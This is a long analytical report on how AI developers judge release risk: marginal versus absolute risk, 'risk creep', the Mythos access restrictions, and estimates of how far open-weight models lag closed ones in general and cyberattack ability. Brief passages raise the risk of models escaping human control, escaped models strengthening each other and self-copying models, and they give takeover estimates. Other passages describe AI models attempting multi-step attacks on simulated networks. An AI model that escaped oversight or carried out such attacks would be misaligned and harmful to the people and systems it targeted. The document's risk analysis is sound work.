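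Most of the people who check and fix flaws in JavaScript software are unpaid volunteers, according to Gascón (2026) in *Newsletter #017*. The foundation that coordinates security reports for many JavaScript projects paused that work from 17 September to 6 October to let the volunteers rest, weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. No emergency occurred, but it is hard to see how volunteers who need a break from the current volume could clear a backlog of tens of thousands.

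Supporters can reply that a shortage of labour is a reason to pay for more of it, and that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have left the same volunteers with the same flaws and far more attackers. This reply is convincing within its limits, but it also means that a developer who defends its safeguards by saying they give people time to prepare should be able to show what people did with that time. Anthropic can so far show 629 patches for open-source software.

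Restricted access also shuts out many defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had accepted about 200 organisations, perhaps one in a thousand of those. It chose partners whose code many others rely on, so a repair by one of them can protect millions of people who never use the model. This does little for a hospital that runs software written for it alone. Such a hospital could use weaker models that were already on sale, and after June it could use Fable 5 within its safeguards. It may not have had an equally strong tool without restrictions until GLM-5.3 came out, which would have given it no head start, because attackers got that model on the same day.

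A further objection is that restricting Mythos kept little from attackers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If so, attackers could already find them with models on general sale. But Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in exploiting flaws, which is a different skill. From the Windows patches that Xiao and colleagues tried, it built eight exploits that gave full control of the machine, while Opus 4.8, the best of the public models they tested, built none. Attackers need to exploit flaws more than defenders do, which supports restricting the model.

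Few of the feared attacks have become public. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The low number of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret, because defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or the flaws may never have been much use to attackers.

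## The view that every release should be judged by absolute risk

The absolute-risk view is that a developer should estimate how much harm its own model could do with its protections in place, and hold the model back if that is too much, even if a rival has already released a more dangerous one. By contrast, the arguments that safeguards are redundant and that they buy time both depend on what other companies have released.

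Most safety-critical industries judge risk in roughly absolute terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that risk managers usually estimate how severe and how likely a harm is, first without protections and then with them, and have explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. The fullest criticism of judging risk by comparison instead is an October 2025 brief from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London. According to the brief, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so a company can't justify weaker safety measures by pointing to a careless competitor.

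Absolute risk is hard to measure, as GovAI concedes, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. Companies have also been vague about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. The case for an absolute standard therefore rests largely on the problems with companies comparing themselves to competitors.

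### What a company would have to know about its rivals

According to GovAI, a company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival has to make three judgements, and no company's framework explains how. It must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If they rely on a rival's published results, they may be comparing results from different tests, and the rival may have exaggerated its own.

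The company must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some protections secret, and talking to the finished model doesn't show outsiders everything its developer did before release. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's. GovAI expects commercial pressure to bias both judgements, since a company saves money if it concludes that its rival is dangerous and careless.

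These two objections are much weaker when the rival is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, fine-tune it and run the same tests on it that they run on their own model, without hidden filters affecting the results.

The third judgement, that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, is hard to make whichever kind of model the rival has. The hypothetical novice described earlier has a 10% chance of success with a free model and an 11% chance with an unguarded closed one. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. No developer is likely to run a laboratory trial that large, and a small trial that finds no meaningful increase may have been unable to detect one.

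For misuse, the third judgement also depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Other harms don't depend on an attacker's choice. GovAI gives the example of chatbots that damage people's mental health or give bad health advice. People are exposed to the model they use, so a second company that relaxes its protections puts a second group of users at risk. A second model also adds to the risk of models escaping human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding another like it nearly doubles the chance that at least one does, and GovAI worries that escaped models could make each other more dangerous.

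### How small increases add up

Even if every company made these judgements perfectly, safety standards could still fall, and suddenly, because the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Once one company drops a protection, others may follow to avoid losing customers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that companies might not wait for a rival to act. If they account for the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

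Standards could also fall gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2% chance of making a dangerous virus without AI. Suppose also that companies are allowed to release any model that raises this chance by at most one percentage point over the best model already available, and that each new model raises it by the full point.

| Release | Novice's chance of success | Added to the best earlier model | Added to a world without AI |
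|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 5th | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 6th | 8% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 20th | 22% | 1 point | 20 points |

Every release passes, but if five companies each release two models a year, the novice's chance rises by one percentage point per release, from 2% to 22% in two years. A rule that kept the chance no more than five points above its level in a world without AI would have stopped the sixth release.

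Risk grows exponentially if the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this danger in using existing models as the baseline. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, 25 releases also take the novice from 2% to about 22%, and the last one alone adds about two points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

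Risk doesn't accumulate like this if companies only match the best model available, or if defences improve as fast as the models do. The example applies only if companies keep slightly surpassing each other, as competitors tend to do.

GovAI compares a gradual rise in risk to water heating too slowly for a frog to notice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep" in a June 2025 report. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six companies whose frameworks GovAI found to compare risk with competitors' models. The Forum also warns that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for all the others.

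A baseline fixed at, say, 2023 prevents this, but the Forum sees drawbacks in that too. A company that keeps to it may fall behind competitors that don't, and may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum suggests a possible compromise in which developers commit to safeguards as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check what that standard is. A company that kept this commitment would not be the first to weaken its safeguards, but it could still weaken them after others did.

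*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the more modest demand that developers should state whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available, and should prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A company could easily report its results against both baselines. For the sixth release in the table, the risk is six points above the first baseline and one point above the second. Readers need both numbers to see that the total is rising and how little would change if the company held the model back.

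### Harm that would have happened anyway

Each release in the table adds something, however small. GovAI also gives an example in which each contribution, taken alone, is zero. A man works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to give him mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mines protects him, but if any one of them had, exposure at the other four would still have made him ill. If responsibility depended only on marginal risk, no mine would be responsible for a disease that the mines together certainly caused. Some courts would hold all five liable.

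GovAI thinks AI companies could face similar claims where several models contribute to harming one person, for instance by generating fake intimate images. A company would be especially vulnerable to such claims if it had recognised a risk, installed safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The brief is not a full legal analysis.

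The example fits a biological attack less well. If the attacker used only one model, the developers of the others contributed nothing to that attack, although they took the same risk. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* offers a closer comparison. It describes a hypothetical laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, or about 11% a year. Ten such laboratories would together have about a 70% chance of causing at least one pandemic in a year, and the risk from the other nine would not excuse any laboratory's own poor security.

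The risks of laboratory leaks add up because one leak doesn't replace another. The risks of misuse add up less, because an attacker who already has nine suitable models gains little from a tenth. GovAI notes that biosecurity researchers sometimes accept the marginal argument, reasoning that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk when several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

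The man in the asbestos example stays healthy only if at least four of the five mines protect him. This is a good reason to hold every mine responsible, and to regulate all five, since no mine can save him by acting alone.

### What the European Union allows

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is close to an absolute standard in most respects. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign must use defined risk tiers with safety margins to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before developing it further or releasing it. If the risks are too high, they must act immediately.

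In *AI Act Documents*, the commitment on protecting models from theft and other unauthorised access exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible with respect to theft, and fairly narrow. It doesn't cover a closed model that merely equals the best open-weight one, or the strongest closed models while open-weight models trail them. But each stronger open-weight release exempts more closed models, so a single developer can move the baseline for everyone in this part of the Code. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker than the open-weight one in general but stronger in biology.

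### Holding open-weight developers to the same standard

Open-weight developers would find an absolute standard harder to meet, because they can count only the protections that survive determined fine-tuning. A model that meets the standard while closed might therefore fail it if its weights were published.

Comparing a release with earlier ones is also more dangerous for open-weight models, because each release permanently raises the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a slippery slope to base an open-weight release on how much risk it adds over the previous one. Tse and colleagues are more willing to compare. They regard the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, and would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. But they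 say a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical once someone gets past its refusals, and others can keep fine-tuning it. They propose defined triggers for retesting a model. The results can inform the next release, although weights already released can't be recalled.

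In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated the absolute risk from open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than in a world where only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of these come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thought such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase nearer 0.3 points or some allowance for worse pandemics. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people would attempt an attack.

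At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights would be that large, but he still concluded that publication would probably do more good than harm. His main worry is that much more powerful AI systems will escape human control, which he thought had a roughly 30% chance of happening. Open-weight models let researchers outside the companies work on preventing this, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

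His conclusion depends heavily on that worry. He put expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. By that estimate, a year of publication has to reduce the danger by only about one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller would need publication to reduce it by about one part in 16, which is much harder to believe.

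Greenblatt said he would not campaign for such releases, and that people who share his worries should not campaign against them. He thought publication would probably become harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He was also more inclined to oppose it once models can speed up research into new biological weapons. He would see less benefit in publishing if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. In the meantime, he recommended much stricter checks on DNA orders. He also recommended filtering virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by half or two-thirds.

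His estimate of 100,000 deaths covers all such models together. A second release of equal ability would add far fewer deaths, because attackers would already have the first. If each later developer counted only the deaths its own release added, every release after the first could look nearly harmless even though people kept dying at the same rate.

Defenders of open-weight models also have arguments that don't depend on any view about AI takeover. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Many companies can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Outside researchers can study and alter the model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible, and they also count the decentralisation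 of power as a benefit. A customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it unchanged, without the risk that a closed developer will raise its prices, change the model or close the customer's account.

Most of these benefits require a good open-weight model, but not necessarily the newest. A hospital that wants summaries of patient notes may lose little by using last year's. The marginal test therefore applies to benefits as well as risks. Developers who say their release adds no danger because similar models are already free should accept that it also adds little privacy or price competition. Older models do less to spread power, because people who have only those models remain behind the few companies with the strongest ones. But publication spreads power only to a limited extent, because few people own computers that can run the largest open-weight models, and fewer could train the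 next one.

### What one company can achieve alone

People who prefer to measure marginal risk can accept much of this criticism and still object that an absolute standard does little good if only one company follows it. In the table's example, a company that refused to make the sixth release would have kept the novice's chance at 7% only until a competitor released a similar model.

Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic now says its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would need protection against government-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time,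 and so keep the commitment, unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect was similar.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, and couldn't make a good case that it was low. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks others would mostly see a company that paused in the meantime as crying wolf. He allows that pausing unilaterally might be the best option in some future situation.

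However, Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for the most worrying uses, because it got many departments to work towards one stated goal. He is unsure whether this was worth the effort. Still, the policy shows that an absolute standard can produce real protections well before a company finds it too burdensome to keep.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who co-wrote the 2025 brief, largely agreed with Anthropic's reasons in their commentary for GovAI. They saw three options for a company that couldn't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could use its escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which they thought preferable. But they regretted the loss of a credible signal, because a company that paused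 would show that it took the risks seriously. They expected much less reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to report absolute risk. This includes analysing the risk that remains after its safeguards for each threat, and acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These reports should make risk creep easier to notice, at least at one company, but they won't stop it if every company reports a high risk and continues because the others are continuing. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should be pressing for strong regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seem to fall short of what its own reasoning suggests.

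## How close open-weight models have come in general ability

The arguments that safeguards are redundant and that they buy time both depend on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. To calculate a lag, take the open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases:

lag = date the open weights came out − date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

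*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, the model scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so by then the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days. An estimate made just after a strong open-weight release will always be lower than one made just before the next.

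This kind of lag measures the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model resembles. The wait for an open-weight model to match today's best closed model could be longer or shorter. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the scale Raschka used with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody could yet know how long the 31-point difference would last.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

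Which closed model an open-weight model matches depends on the tests used. Raschka uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same company's Intelligence Index. Epoch AI combines published results from many tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, which it used to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models (CAISI, 2026). The Epoch AI rows in the table compare published scores without allowing for margins of error.

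| Open-weight model | Weights published | Closed model at about the same level | Lag | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 4 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | o1-preview | 10 months | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | 6 months | Epoch AI |
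| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3 months | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Raschka |

DeepSeek-R1's four-month lag is open to dispute. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared models on reasoning tests they chose themselves, and the original R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. They add that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

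Kimi K2 did badly partly because it answered without working through a problem first. Moonshot released a reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. In CAISI's tests it beat Claude Opus 4, then nearly six months old, on graduate-level science questions (84% against 79%), but it solved only 56% of a set of real software problems, while Opus 4 solved 67%. No single closed model scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking in both subjects.

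When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it had caught up with models that were at the American frontier only weeks before. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, so an attacker needs far more hardware to run a private copy.

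Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

In general ability, open-weight models have also passed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the last leading closed models with inability findings. On Epoch AI's scale, o3 scores 147.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, a lead well within the margin of error, but Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. That is slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology.

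### How different tests become one scale

A single test can't track models for long, because eventually the best ones answer almost everything correctly. Epoch AI and CAISI both get around this with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It compares students who took different exams by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* developed the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

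expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from the available results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The same gap in points can mean a large difference in scores on one test and a small difference on another. Epoch AI gives two tests of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems (*α* = 0.08), and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles (*α* = 0.21). If the best closed model scores 50% on both, an open-weight model eight points behind, the average gap in early 2026, should score about 35% on WeirdML but only 16% on ARC-AGI.

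CAISI uses a simpler formula, which estimates the difficulty of each task and assumes that all tasks distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% success rate means odds of 1.

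CAISI measured a gap of almost exactly 200 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 800, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 999. Since 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, 200 multiply them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore have odds of about 3.2 to 1, a success rate of about 76%. GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, should succeed on the same task about 93% of the time.

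### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Intelligence Index gives nearly the same lag, 2.2 months. CAISI's estimate is four times as long, and its results on individual tests explain much of the difference:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
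| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek has nearly caught up in mathematics and science, but its results are weak in software, abstract reasoning and cyberattack. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, so the three weak ones together count for more in its total than mathematics and science. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

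The tests in the index can also change. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro a score of 52 in April. By July the company listed the model at 44 because it had revised the tests. A lag between two models is therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are private than on tests whose questions are public. One 2026 analysis of 17 tests found a lag of four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. It set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so.

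Developers can do well on public tests without making a model more useful, and Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy. The questions may leak into the training data, or developers may build thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

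Z.ai's GLM-5.2 illustrates the difference. The company placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it only six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test, but on PortBench it was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 and significantly below Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, a longer lag than yaroslavvb's figure of 3.4 months.

Practice on test-like tasks probably doesn't explain all of this. Rewriting a whole program in another language is a different job from repairing one fault, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at it. Open-weight models can also do well on private tests. Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on one that Artificial Analysis uses for long office tasks.

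Some private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's own. Closed developers have also seen or handled some supposedly private questions, which may have raised their models' scores. Even so, the difference between a lag of four to six months and one of eight to ten is large, and attackers' tasks are more likely to resemble unfamiliar work than a published exam.

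All these estimates leave out models that closed companies have built but not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5, its first generally available model of that class. The lag would be longer by these amounts if it were counted from the end of the closed model's training.

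The right date to start measuring the lag depends on what the measurement is for. The public release date is better for judging how long safeguards on a public product make a difference. For Project Glasswing, the defenders' head start began in April, so counting from Fable 5's public release in June would leave out the first two months.

### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026 it found an average lag of four months. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well inside the earlier interval.

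Both estimates generously count an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the closed one isn't significantly better. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of these recalculations. A model that is probably somewhat weaker can therefore pass. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

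The gap has also varied widely around the average. On Epoch AI's scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model for a few weeks. By yaroslavvb's measure, the lag was almost ten months in December 2024.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method. It used data from METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on the time a skilled person would need. The best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means the closed models could handle tasks roughly 1.7 times as long.

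Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. On yaroslavvb's figures, it fell from its peak in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the analysis of public and private tests, it was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new one. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

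The halving is less regular than it looks from that comparison. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is about 70% of eight and a half months rather than half. Three eras are also very few data points for projecting a trend, especially when the people projecting it chose both the models and the tests.

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Three months may now cover more progress than it once did, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days before reasoning models.

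Raschka's figure is probably too low for unfamiliar work, given how much longer the lag has been on private tests. General scores are also only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cyberattack ability than most estimates of the lag in general ability.

### What sets the lag

Rivals can usually work out how a leading company made its latest advance. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company moves ahead by using a promising method to train an impressive model, and others then identify and reproduce the method. Some of this knowledge is public. By the middle of 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computation for each answer, so rivals already knew roughly which approach to try.

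Most of these rivals are now Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, and all but gpt-oss came from Chinese companies. US export rules restrict these companies' access to the best Nvidia chips, though Axios reports that they have obtained some through extensive smuggling networks.

A shortage of chips should lengthen the lag, but a developer that follows needs fewer chips than one that leads. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale less than six months later. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if GPT-5 took only three or four times as many calculations as Kimi K2.5, limits on chips would mainly delay Chinese developers rather than stop them.

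Distillation can shorten the lag further. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer gets worked examples of good reasoning and coding without paying to discover how to produce them. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is to build a competitor.

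American accusations of distillation became more official in 2026. Axios reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training on millions of exchanges with American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three US security agencies made a similar accusation in September against six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

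*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement, and the training-cost figures can't show which view is right, because distillation and better methods would both lower the cost of catching up.

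If distillation matters a lot, closed developers have more control over the lag than you would guess from the release dates. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a company that limits a new model to a few trusted partners also delays its imitators. Once the company sells the model to the public, it has to find the distillers among millions of ordinary customers.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train their models directly on feedback from users, which may also give them an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't see what people do with its model, though Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to theirs and could collect some feedback that way.

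## How close open-weight models have come in cyberattack ability

Evaluators measure hacking ability with two main kinds of test. A narrow task checks a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack without being told what to do at each step.

Open-weight models did poorly on narrow tasks at the start of 2025. In tests by CAISI, DeepSeek-R1 solved 27% of CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web software, and 17% of Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions. By November Kimi K2 Thinking reached 51% and 40%, but the older Claude Opus 4 scored 67% and 47%.

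### AISI's tests of July 2026

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested models on 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, giving each model five attempts at each task. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight called for at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

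AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write). GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

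AISI combined these results to estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| Cost at the developers' advertised prices | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| One full attempt at the 32-step attack | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.6: $85 |
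| One full attempt at the 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5: $85 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if the model fails partly by chance. If it lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, it will probably fail at that step however many times it tries.

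### Why long attacks give a longer lag

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. One reason may be that small differences in reliability matter much more in a long attack. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps in a row, gets one try at each, and succeeds at each with probability *p*:

chance of completing the attack = *p*³²

A model that succeeds at 99% of steps completes the whole attack 72% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% of steps completes it 19% of the time. A test of single steps would show only a four-point difference between them. Real attempts are more forgiving than the formula because a model can usually retry a failed step, but it still has to notice the failure and remember what it was doing.

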